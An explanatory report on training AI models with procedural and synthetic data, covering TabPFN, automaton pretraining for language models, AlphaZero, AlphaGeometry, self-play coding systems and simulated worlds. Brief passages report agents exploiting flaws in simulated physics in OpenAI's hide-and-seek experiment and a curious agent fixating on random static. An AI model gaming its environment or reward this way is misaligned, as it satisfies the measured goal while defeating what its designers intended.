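Networks trained on the output of random programs have learned little that helps with real tasks, even though such programs can in principle produce any pattern. Researchers get better results from generators designed for a particular kind of task. The clearest success is with tabular data, where models trained only on artificial tables now predict values in real tables better than the best earlier methods on most benchmarks. In language, procedural data has had a smaller role, as a short first stage before training on ordinary text.

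### Learning to fill in tables

Suppose a hospital has a table of past patients, with columns for age, blood pressure, test results and whether the patient recovered, and wants to predict recovery for new patients. For about 20 years the best methods for this were large collections of decision trees, such as CatBoost and XGBoost, which are trained from scratch on each new table. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes TabPFN, a transformer that learned to make such predictions from about 130 million artificial tables.

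Each artificial table comes from a random causal model. The generator draws a set of quantities and arrows that run from causes to effects without forming a loop. It gives each arrow a random function, such as a small neural network with random weights, a decision tree or a rule that sorts numbers into categories. To make a row, it assigns random numbers to the quantities that have no causes, calculates the rest by following the arrows, and adds a little noise at each arrow. It then picks some quantities as columns and one as the answer, and leaves the others out.

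For example, suppose that A causes B and C, which together cause D. The functions are B = A² and C = −A, and D is "yes" if B + C is greater than 1. Ignoring the noise, the values 2, 1, −1 and −2 for A give these four rows, in which the generator has left out A and hidden the last answer:

| B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | −2 | yes |
| 1 | −1 | no |
| 1 | 1 | yes |
| 4 | 2 | ? |

The network receives the whole table and is trained to minimize log loss on the hidden answers. The right answer here is "yes", because 4 + 2 is greater than 1. The next table has different arrows and different functions, so remembering this one doesn't help. The network has to get better at working out an unfamiliar relationship from a limited number of rows.

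After training, the weights stay fixed. A user enters a real table in which some answers are known and others are not, and the network uses in-context learning to fill in the unknown ones in a single pass. The ideal network would average over all the causal models the generator could have drawn, just as it would with random programs. The generator also deletes entries, distorts scales and groups numbers into bands, so the network learns to cope with the faults of real tables.

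Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. They scaled the scores so that the best method on each dataset got 1 and the worst got 0. On the 29 datasets where the task was to predict a category, TabPFN averaged 0.939 with default settings and CatBoost averaged 0.752. Four hours of tuning raised CatBoost only to 0.822, while TabPFN's untuned predictions took 2.8 seconds on average. TabPFN also matched default CatBoost's accuracy with half as many training rows.

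In one demonstration, TabPFN received the positions of 1,000 photons from a double-slit experiment, in which light passing through two narrow slits forms a striped pattern on a screen. It predicted the pattern, although nothing in its training came from physics.

### Why small tables suit the method

A small table fits entirely into the model's input, so the model can learn everything specific to the problem after training. It also loses little by starting without factual knowledge. Hollmann and colleagues point out that a word means much the same thing in every document, but the same value can mean completely different things in different tables. Even a model trained on real tables would therefore have few facts to reuse.

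Many different relationships also fit a small table, such as one with 200 patients and 30 columns, about equally well, so a method's success depends heavily on which of them it treats as plausible. Training on millions of artificial causal models gives TabPFN reasonable assumptions about which relationships are plausible. A table with a million rows rules out most wrong answers by itself, so good assumptions matter less. Hollmann and colleagues advised users to expect better results from older methods on tables with more than 10,000 rows, though 76 per cent of the datasets on OpenML, a popular public collection, are smaller than that.

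Later versions have raised this limit. *TabPFN-3* (2026), from Prior Labs, the company that now develops the model, describes a version trained on more than 8 trillion tokens of artificial tables and no real ones. (A token is the unit of data a model reads, such as a short word.) On 13 real datasets with between 100,000 and a million rows, this version outperformed tree methods tuned for eight hours. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports first place on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real datasets. The model's rating is 130 Elo points above that of AutoGluon, a system that tunes and combines many methods. On the scale used in chess, that gap means winning about two comparisons out of three.

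Other developers have succeeded with the same approach. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes two more models, TabICL and TabFM, trained on artificial tables generated by causal models.

The remaining weaknesses are mostly in tables where the new rows differ from the old ones. BeyondArena, another benchmark, includes tests where a model has to make predictions for a hospital missing from its data or for a later period. Carefully tuned conventional neural networks still do best on these tests and on the largest tables, although Prior Labs found no such gap on tables with up to 100,000 rows. The advantage may also depend on the field. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* found that older methods do equally well in medicine.

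TabPFN-3.5 can also use tables with pictures in some cells, but it relies on a separate vision model, trained on real images, to turn each picture into numbers. Training on synthetic tables taught TabPFN to find relationships between columns, but it didn't teach it to interpret images.

### A first stage for language models

Nobody has produced a fluent language model from procedural data alone. Lee and colleagues used random cellular automata as a first stage of training before ordinary text, and Jiang and colleagues used simple operations on lists and brackets. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues, 2026) compared automata with artificial grammars, piano music and protein sequences. The table gives their main results for how much training a model with this first stage needs to match the final loss of a model without it.

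| Study | First stage | Model size | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lee and colleagues | 164 million tokens from automata | 400 million to 3 billion parameters | up to about 38 per cent of tokens |
| Jiang and colleagues | 2 to 10 million tokens from simple algorithms | up to 1.3 billion parameters | 14 to 45 per cent of the text |
| Veitsman and colleagues | several sources, including 200 million tokens from a grammar | GPT-2-small, a 12-layer model | about 40 per cent of tokens in the best cases |

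The largest model in Lee and colleagues' study had 3 billion parameters and trained on 98 billion tokens of educational web pages. When it was first trained on 164 million tokens of automaton data, it needed only about 61 billion tokens of text to match the final loss of the same model trained on text alone. It reached that loss 1.6 times as fast, and the automaton data replaced roughly 37 billion tokens of text. By the end of training, its perplexity was about 6 per cent lower than that of the text-only model, a difference of 0.09 bits per token.

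Lee and colleagues also compared automata with real text in the first stage. The model that started on text had 1.6 billion tokens, against 164 million for automata, and could keep what it had learned about individual words. Starting on automata still led to a perplexity about 5 per cent lower. The researchers suggest that a model that starts on text first learns shallow patterns, such as which words tend to occur together. Automata have no such patterns, so the model has to infer the hidden rule. Text is also very repetitive, while every automaton sequence has a new rule.

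The effect on practical tasks was mixed. A 1.6-billion-parameter model solved 37.9 per cent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K within 32 attempts, up from 36.6 per cent. On BigBench-Lite, a collection of reasoning tasks, accuracy over four attempts rose from 25.9 to 36.5 per cent. A small gain on a programming test was not statistically significant.

Jiang and colleagues needed much less procedural data. Their sequences have at most 128 tokens and come from operations such as sorting a list, removing its duplicates or merging two lists. After training on 2.1 million tokens of this data, a small model needed 45 per cent less web text to reach its usual loss. This reduced a 655-million-token sample by about 295 million tokens, or 140 for each procedural token. The reduction was 33 per cent for code and 14 per cent for mathematics written in ordinary language. Adding 2.1 million tokens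 of web text instead would have enlarged the sample by only 0.3 per cent, which could hardly have had a comparable effect.

Procedural data cannot keep replacing text at this rate for long, because adding more of it did not reliably help. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, a few million tokens gave most of the benefit, and larger amounts were sometimes worse. Lee and colleagues found a similar peak with automata whose cells had 10 or 15 possible states. Data from automata with only two states kept improving the model as the amount grew. That is more promising for replacing text altogether, but the experiment stopped far short of doing so.

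### When real text works better

Veitsman and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion. They trained models on a few hundred million tokens of English, Dutch and Chinese after a first stage on other data. Starting with music, grammars or 16-state automata lowered the later loss on this text, but starting with English Wikipedia lowered it far more. On tests of grammar, reading and knowledge, only Wikipedia reliably improved scores, by about 1.2 percentage points on tasks that needed no further training. The best estimate of the gain from the automata was 0.4 points, and the uncertainty range included zero.

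Most of their sources would also fail the strict test for synthetic data. People composed and played the piano music, and the protein sequences describe real organisms. The grammar generates strings of meaningless numbers, but Veitsman and colleagues derived its 2,664 rules and their probabilities from sentences in the *Wall Street Journal*. Only the automata and a control made of random numbers would pass. The 16-state automata helped less than the music and grammars did, and a noisier kind with 256 states had lost its early advantage by 220 million tokens of text.

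The two studies disagree about whether real text makes a better first stage than automata. A likely reason is the amount of text in the second stage, though this is uncertain because the studies also differ in model size, languages and kinds of automata. Lee and colleagues' models trained on at least 4 billion tokens of text, and would have learned most common words and constructions from that alone. Veitsman and colleagues' models had far less text to learn from, so extra English helped them more. If this is right, procedural data is most useful for models that will also train on plenty of text, and is a poor substitute when text is scarce.

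It is also unclear whether the benefit lasts as models grow. On one collection of web pages, Lee and colleagues' improvement in perplexity fell from 8.6 per cent with 400 million parameters to 5.8 per cent with 3 billion. On another, it rose from 4 per cent with 1.6 billion parameters to 6 per cent with 3 billion. Leading language models train on trillions of tokens, and nobody has published a test of this method at that scale.

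### Which parts of the network carry the benefit

A transformer consists mainly of attention layers, which bring in information from earlier positions in the sequence, and feed-forward layers (MLPs), which process each position separately. To find out which kind is responsible for the benefit of procedural training, Lee et al. and Jiang et al. trained models on procedural data, then reset some of the layers to random values before training on real data. If the benefit disappears when one kind of layer is reset, it came from what those layers had learned.

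Lee and colleagues found that resetting the attention layers did the most damage for both web text and code. Keeping the MLPs made almost no difference for code, and for web text the model did better when they were reset. Jiang and colleagues also found that attention mattered most for pure code, but they got the opposite result for ordinary language, where keeping only the MLPs reduced the web text required from 55 to 42 per cent of the usual amount. Neither group has a full explanation, but they used different generators, so the MLPs may have learned something useful from Jiang's list operations and something unhelpful from Lee's automata.

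Attention layers are a plausible place for a general skill. Lee and colleagues looked for induction heads, parts of an attention layer that find an earlier copy of the current symbol and retrieve what came after it. If "Dr Okafor" appears early in a document, an induction head helps the model predict "Okafor" the next time "Dr" appears. They tested only for the first step, finding the earlier copy, and found 22 times as many heads that did this in models trained on automata as in untrained models. The same operation works on any kind of symbol, which would explain how training on automata can help with English.

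Jiang and colleagues saw a similar effect in a task where a model reads 30 pairs of symbols and must recall which symbol was paired with a given one. Training first on balanced brackets raised accuracy from about 10 to 98 per cent. A model has to look back to the opening bracket to close it correctly, so the two tasks probably need the same mechanism.

Shuffling the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement, sharply reduced accuracy. This suggests that procedural training does more than bring the weights to a convenient size. Shuffling the symbols in the training sequences instead removed the benefit, so the order of the symbols mattered and not just their frequencies.

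Skills from different generators can be combined. Jiang and colleagues put the attention layers of a model that had learned to remove duplicates and the MLPs of one that had learned an automaton into a single model. After further training, the combined model averaged 89.3 per cent on four tasks involving recall, addition and sorting. A model without procedural training averaged 57.4 per cent, and the best model with layers from only one generator averaged 80.6 per cent.

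### Images

Research on artificial images started earlier. Lee and colleagues recount that several groups trained vision networks on fractals and other patterns from short graphics programs, and found that what the networks learned carried over well to real images. One group argued that the artificial images need to share general statistics with natural ones, such as the amount of detail at large and small scales. If so, the designer of the generator has to know something about how the world looks.

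More recent work suggests that the first stage need not use images. In *Can you learn to see without images?* (2026), Shinnick and colleagues first trained vision transformers on procedural data and found that this helped them learn to see. Jiang and colleagues, the same five researchers, think the two sets of results suggest that procedural data may teach mechanisms that work for any kind of input. As in the language studies, the procedural data is only a warm-up, here before training on real images.

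### Transfer without further training

A model that trains on text after its first stage can correct what the first stage taught it wrongly. Doing well on a new kind of data without further training is harder, and the evidence from small models is discouraging. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, trained networks on 165 gigabytes of text, images, sound or a mixture of these. They then froze the weights and used the networks to compress a gigabyte of each kind of data from sources outside the training set.

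The networks did well on the kinds of data they had trained on. The best one reduced sound recordings to 49 per cent of their original size, including the space for the network itself, compared with 54 per cent for the audio format FLAC. On kinds of data missing from their training, the networks did not beat standard compressors. Training on several kinds of data at once also brought little transfer between them. A network trained on 33 gigabytes of text compressed text better than one trained on 82.5 gigabytes of text and 82.5 gigabytes of images or sound.

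These results don't test procedural data, because all the training data was real. They do weigh against the hope that any large, varied dataset will teach a small network to predict everything. Procedural data might do better, partly because a generator can use a different rule for each sequence, so the network has to infer it. Sound recordings share many regularities, and a small network can do well by memorising them. Cowsik and colleagues' self-play models, which are of similar size, showed some transfer to text and images.

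Model size may also explain much of the result. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues used networks with at most about 20 million parameters, and they contrast their findings with those for large language models such as Chinchilla.

### What real data still contributes

The language studies measure how much procedural data helps a model that is later trained on text. Lee and colleagues' largest model trained on about 600 tokens of text for every token from an automaton. Before training on text, all three groups reset the part of the network that represents individual symbols, because a symbol in an automaton or a sorted list has no counterpart in English. Without any text, their models would have learned no English words. A saving of 40 per cent is therefore weak evidence that procedural data could replace text entirely, especially since the benefit often levels off after a few million tokens.

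TabPFN is much stronger evidence, because it is trained on artificial tables with no real data afterward. *Real-TabPFN* (2025) reports that further training on real tables improved an early version's results on 29 small datasets. But this extra training isn't essential, since TabPFN-3, which trained only on artificial tables, scored 72 Elo points above an older model that had it. TabPFN-3 also had a better architecture, so the comparison doesn't rule out a benefit from real tables.

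Real tables still influenced TabPFN, because Hollmann and colleagues used them to choose its generator's settings. They trained many trial models and scored them on a set of real tables, which they kept separate from the tables in the final tests. As with Cowsik and colleagues' settings, choosing settings this way passes very little information from the real tables to the model.

More information about real data enters through the design of the generator, which people write to imitate what they have noticed in real tables. Prior Labs found that an earlier version of TabPFN struggled with rapidly oscillating patterns, so it changed the generator to produce better examples of them. The company added tables with spatial patterns because many real tables contain latitudes and longitudes, and tables that change over time because real ones often do. For TabPFN-3.5, it added more tables in which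 the test rows come from a new group, because earlier models had done badly on real data of this kind.

This kind of training is still synthetic-only, since none of its examples are recorded from the world. It shows that a model can become better than any hand-built method at a useful real task without training on any real examples. But the designers already knew the main features of real tables, such as missing values, categories, unmeasured causes and changes over time, and they could test each new generator on real data within weeks. Nobody has a comparable list for everything a person can learn to do. A developer who wanted general intelligence from procedural data would have to find such a list, or use a source as broad as random programs and accept that very little of its output resembles the tasks that matter.

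## Learning from self-play and simulated worlds

TabPFN's designers had to notice what real tables are like and build those properties into the generator. An agent that makes its own data by acting needs less help, because the data change as the agent improves. In chess, for example, masters playing each other run into much subtler problems than beginners do, under the same rules. An agent that plays against copies of itself always has an opponent of its own strength, so nobody has to list the situations it should learn to handle.

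### How AlphaZero learned

The best-known success of this method is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). It starts with a neural network with random weights. The network takes in a position and gives a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the game's result, from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

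Before each move, AlphaZero explores about 800 lines of play from the current position. At every point in a line, it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average estimated result of the lines that have continued with the move, and P is the probability the network gave it. N is the number of lines that have passed through the position, and n is the number of those that continued with this move. The constant c sets how readily the search tries moves it has explored less.

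Suppose c is 1 and 100 lines have passed through a position. The network gave move A a probability of 50 per cent, and 80 lines have followed it, with an average result of 0.1. It gave move B only 10 per cent, and 4 lines have followed it, with an average of 0.3. The formula gives about 0.16 for A and 0.5 for B, so the next line follows B. If B's average stays high, most of the later lines will follow it too, and the search will have corrected the network's initial estimate.

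AlphaZero then picks a move at random, in proportion to how many lines tried each one, and plays both sides in this way until the game ends. Training adjusts the network to predict the share of lines that went to each move and the result of the game. If B received 600 of the 800 lines, the network's probability for B moves from 10 per cent towards 75. A better network improves the next search, which in turn gives the network better targets.

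The network therefore learns by prediction, with log loss as the penalty for its move probabilities, but it predicts the output of its own search instead of the contents of a fixed file. A win, draw or loss carries at most about 1.6 bits of information for a whole game, and the search makes up for this by providing a detailed target for every move.

AlphaZero learned chess by playing 44 million games against itself in nine hours, using about 5,000 specialised chips. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, winning 28 and drawing the rest. It examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, so it relied much more on choosing which positions to examine. AlphaZero also beat Elmo, a leading program for shogi (Japanese chess), which has more possible positions than chess, about 10^71 compared with 10^47 according to *Learning to Play* (2026). In Go, AlphaZero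 slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program built only for that game, even though AlphaZero didn't use the board's symmetry.

AlphaZero trained on no human games, so its training data was entirely synthetic. But people did supply a program that lists the legal moves, updates the board and determines the winner. This program simulates the game perfectly, so AlphaZero could look many moves ahead without errors in the simulated positions. That is a large advantage, because a simulator that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has only about a 61 per cent chance of simulating 50 steps without an error.

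A later DeepMind system, MuZero, mastered many games without being given their rules, as Kahn (2026) recounts in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*. MuZero learned to predict the consequences of its moves and used those predictions to search for good moves. But it learned by playing in a simulator that enforced the rules, so people still supplied the rules indirectly.

AlphaZero's learning method works for several games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each one, and the network that plays chess cannot play Go. A generally intelligent agent would have to learn a new game from its input or from a little practice, and nothing in AlphaZero's training rewarded that.

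### Theorems from random diagrams

In formal mathematics, a proof checker can verify whether a proof is correct. DeepMind's AlphaProof treats proving as a game and is rewarded for correct proofs. In 2024 it reached silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025). *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) reports that AlphaProof first learned from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more.

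AlphaProof relied on human mathematics, even though humans wrote only one in a thousand of the proofs it learned from. Starting with human proofs enabled it to solve some problems itself, which gave it successes to reinforce. Most of the problems it practised on also came from human mathematics, which a language model translated into formal statements.

DeepMind trained AlphaGeometry, published in January 2024, without human proofs or problems. Its generator draws a random diagram using simple constructions, such as placing a point or taking the midpoint of a line segment. A deduction engine then applies rules of geometry until it finds no new facts. For each fact, the generator traces back the steps that led to it and keeps only the parts of the diagram needed to prove it. The result is a theorem with a proof, and DeepMind made about 100 million of these.

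The most useful synthetic proofs need an object that isn't in the theorem's statement. Suppose sides AB and AC of triangle ABC have equal lengths. To prove that the angles at B and C are equal, one can add the midpoint D of BC. The sides of triangle ABD then match those of triangle ACD, so the angles of the two triangles match too. A prover has to think of adding D, since it isn't part of the theorem. About 9 million of the synthetic proofs contained such an addition.

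DeepMind trained a language model on these proofs from random weights. When the deduction engine gets stuck on a problem, the model suggests an addition to the diagram, and the engine tries again. The engine solved 14 of 30 Olympiad problems on its own, 18 with hand-written suggestions, and 25 with the model, which is close to the average for gold medallists.

This is good evidence that a model trained only on synthetic data can learn a skill that people think of as insight. However, people wrote the deduction rules, chose constructions that suit Olympiad geometry, and translated the test problems into a formal language. As with TabPFN, the designers knew what kind of problem the model would face.

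### Language models that set their own problems

*Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a system that invents its own practice problems in a much wider field, computer programming. One language model both proposes the problems and solves them, and an ordinary computer checks the results by running code.

Suppose the model proposes a program that reverses a list and then deletes the first item. For the input [1, 2, 3], the output is [2, 1]. The system can make three kinds of task from this. In a deduction task, the model gets the program and the input and must work out the output. In an abduction task, it gets the program and the output and must find an input that fits, so [1, 2, 7] would also be correct. In an induction task, it gets several inputs and their outputs and must write the program.

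The solver gets a reward for correct answers. The proposer gets 1 minus the solver's success rate, or nothing if the solver always or never succeeds. A task the solver gets right in two of eight attempts therefore gives the proposer 0.75. This pushes the proposer towards tasks that are hard but possible for the solver, similar to the challenge an equal opponent provides in chess.

The system uses no human examples of problems and answers, but its published algorithm starts with a language model trained on text, so the word "zero" in the title can mislead. That model can already write working programs, and it learned from human code what makes a task interesting. Better scores after self-play could come partly from new skills and partly from more reliable use of what the model had learned from people.

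Work on this design in 2026 has the same limitation. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* also uses language models both to set and to solve the problems. Cowsik and colleagues' experiment is the nearest equivalent that starts from random weights, but its results are far more modest.

### Learning to reason before learning language

In the position paper *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue that models trained to predict text learn shallow correlations, which later reinforcement learning can't fully undo. They propose starting training with reinforcement learning instead of text.

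Their first evidence is a test of whether language models can use familiar skills in unfamiliar programming languages. One, BF, has only eight commands and closely resembles the language that Cowsik and colleagues' generator uses. In the other, Befunge, the program is a grid, and execution can move across it in any direction. The models received the full rules and some worked examples, then had to write very simple programs.

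| Task | GPT-4o | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BF: print a two-letter word | 13% | 65% |
| BF: copy five characters | 0% | 95% |
| BF: sort five items | 0% | 1% |
| Befunge: print a two-letter word | 100% | 93% |
| Befunge: Fibonacci numbers | 0% | 0% |
| Befunge: factorial | 0% | 0% |

The printing scores are for prompts with ten examples. All of these tasks are easy in Python, so Han and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning was tied to the languages they knew. Both models date from 2024, so their failures are a poor guide to what later models can do, but the comparison between them is more useful. OpenAI had given o1 extensive reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which probably explains its lead on BF. But o1 had trained on text first, so its lead is evidence for adding reinforcement learning to text training, not for leaving text out.

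Han and colleagues also trained agents to play Go on a 9-by-9 board. One agent learned only by reinforcement, starting from random weights. Others first imitated games by the top 100 players and then switched to reinforcement, with a penalty for straying from what they had imitated. The first agent won 66 per cent of its games against an agent with a mild penalty and 92 per cent against one with a strict penalty.

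The penalty probably causes much of this difference. Han and colleagues accept that without it, and with unlimited training, both methods could play equally well. They included it because developers use similar penalties on language models, which may otherwise produce gibberish that happens to score well. The experiment supports the claim that staying close to human play can hold an agent back, but it is weaker evidence that starting from human play does so.

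A third test used a small language model, Qwen 1.5B, that had already been trained on text. The model had to pick which of four vectors was at right angles to a given one. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on new questions from 89 to 93 per cent. When the model first trained on questions paired with answers, it got every training question right but only 80 per cent of the new ones. It had learned to answer at once instead of working through the steps.

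Starting with reinforcement learning is difficult because an untrained model almost never does anything worth rewarding. A language model choosing at random from roughly 40,000 tokens at each step has about a 1 in 10^46 chance of producing a particular ten-token answer. With only ten symbols to choose from, the chance is 1 in 10^10, and a large computer can make that many attempts. Han and colleagues therefore propose starting with synthetic tasks that use few symbols, such as logic games with randomly generated rules, and gradually making them harder. Developers would then keep the network's middle layers, where they expect the reasoning to be, and replace the input and output layers to adapt it to language.

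They also want to store knowledge in an external memory that the model learns to search. This fits the idea that a synthetic-only model could get its facts after training, though their plan includes further training on language. They have not trained a language model this way, and they list serious doubts. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation, the synthetic tasks may be too narrow, and reasoning may be hard to separate from knowledge. For example, someone choosing a cup for very hot coffee may be reasoning about heat or just remembering what people usually do. The proposal depends on choosing tasks that teach general reasoning, and nobody has settled which tasks would do that.

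### Ineffable Intelligence

David Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, has attracted the largest investment in learning without human data. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion, Europe's largest seed round ever, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (Kahn, 2026). Sovereign AI (2026), the UK government's investment programme, also funded the company.

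In a joint announcement with Google Cloud (2026), Ineffable says it plans to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience, starting with elementary motor skills, without relying on human data. It expects this system to rediscover language, science, mathematics and technology and then go beyond them.

FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?* reports that Silver calls human data a fossil fuel. The comparison makes sense because human data took centuries to build up and developers can use it up quickly, whereas an agent can keep generating experience. But fossil fuels also powered the industry that builds solar panels, and human data might likewise be useful for starting a model's training, even if it is a poor way to continue it.

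Silver also argues that human judgement can hold a learner back. Kahn's example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert commentators thought the move was a mistake, but it proved key to winning the game. If human raters had assigned the rewards, they might have trained AlphaGo not to play it. This is a good argument against relying on human raters but a weaker one for discarding human data, because AlphaGo had begun by imitating human games and still found the move.

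Ineffable has published little about how it will train its system. NVIDIA, which is working with the company on its computing infrastructure, describes a shift towards models that learn "through simulation and experience" and says the training will use forms of experience quite different from human language. NVIDIA and Google are both investors in Ineffable and suppliers to it, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence. The company's hiring is better evidence of its plans. Early staff include people who worked on XLand, a DeepMind system that generates games in a three-dimensional world, and in September 2026 the company advertised for a "Simulated Universes Engineer", according to FutureSearch. One of the new cofounders, Wojciech Czarnecki, previously worked on teams of agents that learned to play capture the flag in a simulated world.

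There are no results yet. Stanciuc (2026) noted in June that the company had no product (*AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). After the September hires, FutureSearch found no papers, demonstrations or benchmark scores. Its median forecast for a first public result is November 2027, most likely in games or simulated environments. Some investors have taken the idea seriously enough to fund it, but the evidence for it still comes from AlphaZero and related systems.

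Learning without human data is also a looser condition than training only on synthetic data. A robot that learned by pushing objects around a laboratory would use no human data, but it would train on recordings of the physical world, which are not synthetic. Ineffable's public statements do not rule out this kind of training.

### Experience of the real world

Silver had already argued for real-world experience before founding the company. In their 2025 essay, Silver and Richard Sutton, another pioneer of reinforcement learning, describe agents that learn over months or years from their own actions. A health assistant might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a scientific agent might control a telescope or a robotic arm.

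Reinforcement learning in simulators has matched or beaten people at backgammon, poker, StarCraft II and many other games. But Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents trained this way did not progress from simulation to reality. They attribute this to the difference between closed problems with exact rewards and open-ended problems whose rewards seem ill-defined. Language models overtook these agents because human text contains examples of a huge range of tasks. Silver and Sutton hope to combine that range with AlphaZero's ability to discover things for itself, by having agents learn from the real world.

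In their essay, they also object that a strong learner would quickly outstrip any fixed generator of synthetic data. This is true of a generator with a limited range, such as one that prints only short bracket sequences. A generator of random programs has no such limit in principle, because it can always draw a longer program. In practice, though, a strong learner could already predict nearly all of the short programs and would learn little from most new samples. An agent that seeks out what it cannot yet do would waste less of its training.

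Silver and Sutton argue that inherited ideas need testing against reality. An agent trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and only observation and experiment could correct it. An agent trained only on synthetic data would not inherit such errors, but it would also have no observations of our world from which to form better ideas. It could take in those observations as input after training, if it had learned how to investigate an unfamiliar place.

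Simulators are attractive because they are cheap. The physicist Kyle Cranmer, whom Harris quotes, expects reinforcement learning to work well where experiments are fast and nearly free, as in Go, and points out that physical experiments take time and money. They can also be dangerous. The physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad would like an agent to control the magnets that steer protons around the Large Hadron Collider, but an early error could melt the beam pipe. An accurate simulator of the collider would remove that danger, but it would have to incorporate physical measurements, so a model trained in it would not be learning from synthetic data alone.

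### Whether an open-ended world can be built from nothing

A simulator could replace human text only if it kept producing new kinds of problems as the agent improved, and if the skills the agent learned were useful in the real world. Chess produces new kinds of problems only within a narrow range, and the skills it teaches are mostly not useful outside the game.

One way to get variety is to generate it with a language model. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes Eurekaverse, in which a language model writes a series of increasingly difficult obstacle courses. A simulated robot learned parkour on them, and the skills carried over to a real robot. Another system, RoboGen, uses a language model to invent tasks and build the scenes for them. These methods work partly because the language model was trained on human text, which contains information about what a staircase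 is and why a robot might need to climb one. That reliance on human data rules them out for synthetic-only training.

Designers can also write the world by hand, as in XLand. Such a world may contain no recordings, but it has floors, solid objects and things an agent can pick up, because its designers live among them. Under the strict version of the question, this is allowed if the physics is invented. But the more closely the designers imitate our world from memory, the more their knowledge supplies information that would otherwise come from data.

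Difficult tasks take less work to create when agents compete against each other. In a 2019 OpenAI experiment, two teams played hide-and-seek in a simulated yard with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters from the boxes, the seekers learned to use the ramps to climb over the walls, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away first. OpenAI had not rewarded the agents for building or climbing. But the sequence ended when the agents ran out of things to do with boxes and ramps. Some of the last tricks, such as riding on top of a moving box, exploited flaws in the simulated physics and would be useless in a real yard.

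The purest option is a world with a few simple rules and no designed objects, such as the Game of Life. Some such worlds can run any computation, so in principle they can contain anything a computer could simulate. Researchers would still have to find one where interesting problems arise in a reasonable time, and biological evolution, the obvious precedent, took an enormous amount of computation. If the rules are instead drawn at random, few of the resulting worlds will be useful for training an agent, just as few random programs produce useful training data. Sutton and Khurram Javed add that the real world will always be more complex than any simulator of it.

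It seems possible to build an open-ended simulator without data from humans or the physical world. No one has yet worked out how to make one that is also relevant to our world without building in knowledge of it.

### Where the reward would come from

A model learning to predict can get its training signal from any sequence of data, because the next symbol shows how good the prediction was. But a simulated world provides no goal unless somebody defines one, and goals are hard to define well. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 learned without human games, but its designers had to use their knowledge of the game to choose small rewards for things like collecting gold, because winning was too distant a goal to learn from.

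Language models can now do some of the work of writing rewards. In a system called Eureka, a language model writes the reward as code and revises it based on the training results. *Weights or Skills?* reports that Eureka's rewards did better than expert-written ones on 83 per cent of 29 simulated robot tasks. This saves human effort, but the model learned what makes a good reward from human text.

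Rewards can also come from learning itself. *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sorts these intrinsic rewards into those for curiosity, for developing distinct skills, and for visiting as many different situations as possible. None of these requires human supervision, so all would be allowed in synthetic-only training.

If a curious agent is rewarded for seeing things it cannot predict, it may watch a screen of random static forever, because static never becomes predictable. A better rule rewards the agent for improving its predictions. It then gets no reward for watching static or a blank wall, but a large one for working on a puzzle it is beginning to understand. Cowsik and colleagues use a rule of this kind to reward their generator. Even with such a rule, a curious agent learns whatever its world contains, so a world full of elaborate but useless patterns could occupy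 it indefinitely.

Silver and Sutton mention the hypothesis that a single simple reward could produce broad intelligence, because achieving even a simple goal in a complex environment may take many skills. For example, an animal that only has to find food must learn to navigate, remember and avoid predators. The hypothesis depends on the environment being rich enough to require those skills, so training in simulation would still need a good simulator.

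To make an agent useful, they propose a reward that people adjust. A user might ask to get fitter, and a neural network would turn that request into a reward based on some combination of heart rate, sleep and steps, then revise it using the user's feedback. They think a small amount of human data could direct a large amount of learning this way. An agent trained only on synthetic data could not have this feedback during training, but it could train on millions of randomly chosen goals, each given as part of its input, and receive a real goal afterward. It would understand that goal only in the terms its simulator had used, such as placing a purple cube beside a ramp. A user would have to teach it any other terms through its input.

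## How rarely synthetic data would resemble our world

Jorge Luis Borges imagined a library that holds every possible book of 410 pages, including *Hamlet*. A short program could print the whole library, so a model could be trained on everything that anyone could write at that length. But *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) points out that the directions for finding a particular book would be as complex as the book's own text.

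Random programs are a better source than the library because they print things with short descriptions more often. Anything without a short description would still be very rare, as it is in the library. The convergence proof avoids this problem by assuming unlimited samples and a perfect network. Without those, a model could predict its training data extremely well and still be useless in a world like ours.

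### The weight of an intricate world

An environment with a complexity of K bits has a prior weight of about 2^−K, so each extra bit halves its weight. For a rough estimate of a human language's complexity, suppose it has 20,000 common words, and the form of each takes 15 bits to specify beyond the language's general sound patterns. The vocabulary then takes 300,000 bits, not counting grammar or meaning. Its prior weight is 2^−300,000, which is a decimal point followed by about 90,000 zeros. The genome of the bacterium *E. coli* takes even more bits, about 9 million, because it has about 4.6 million letters at close to 2 bits each.

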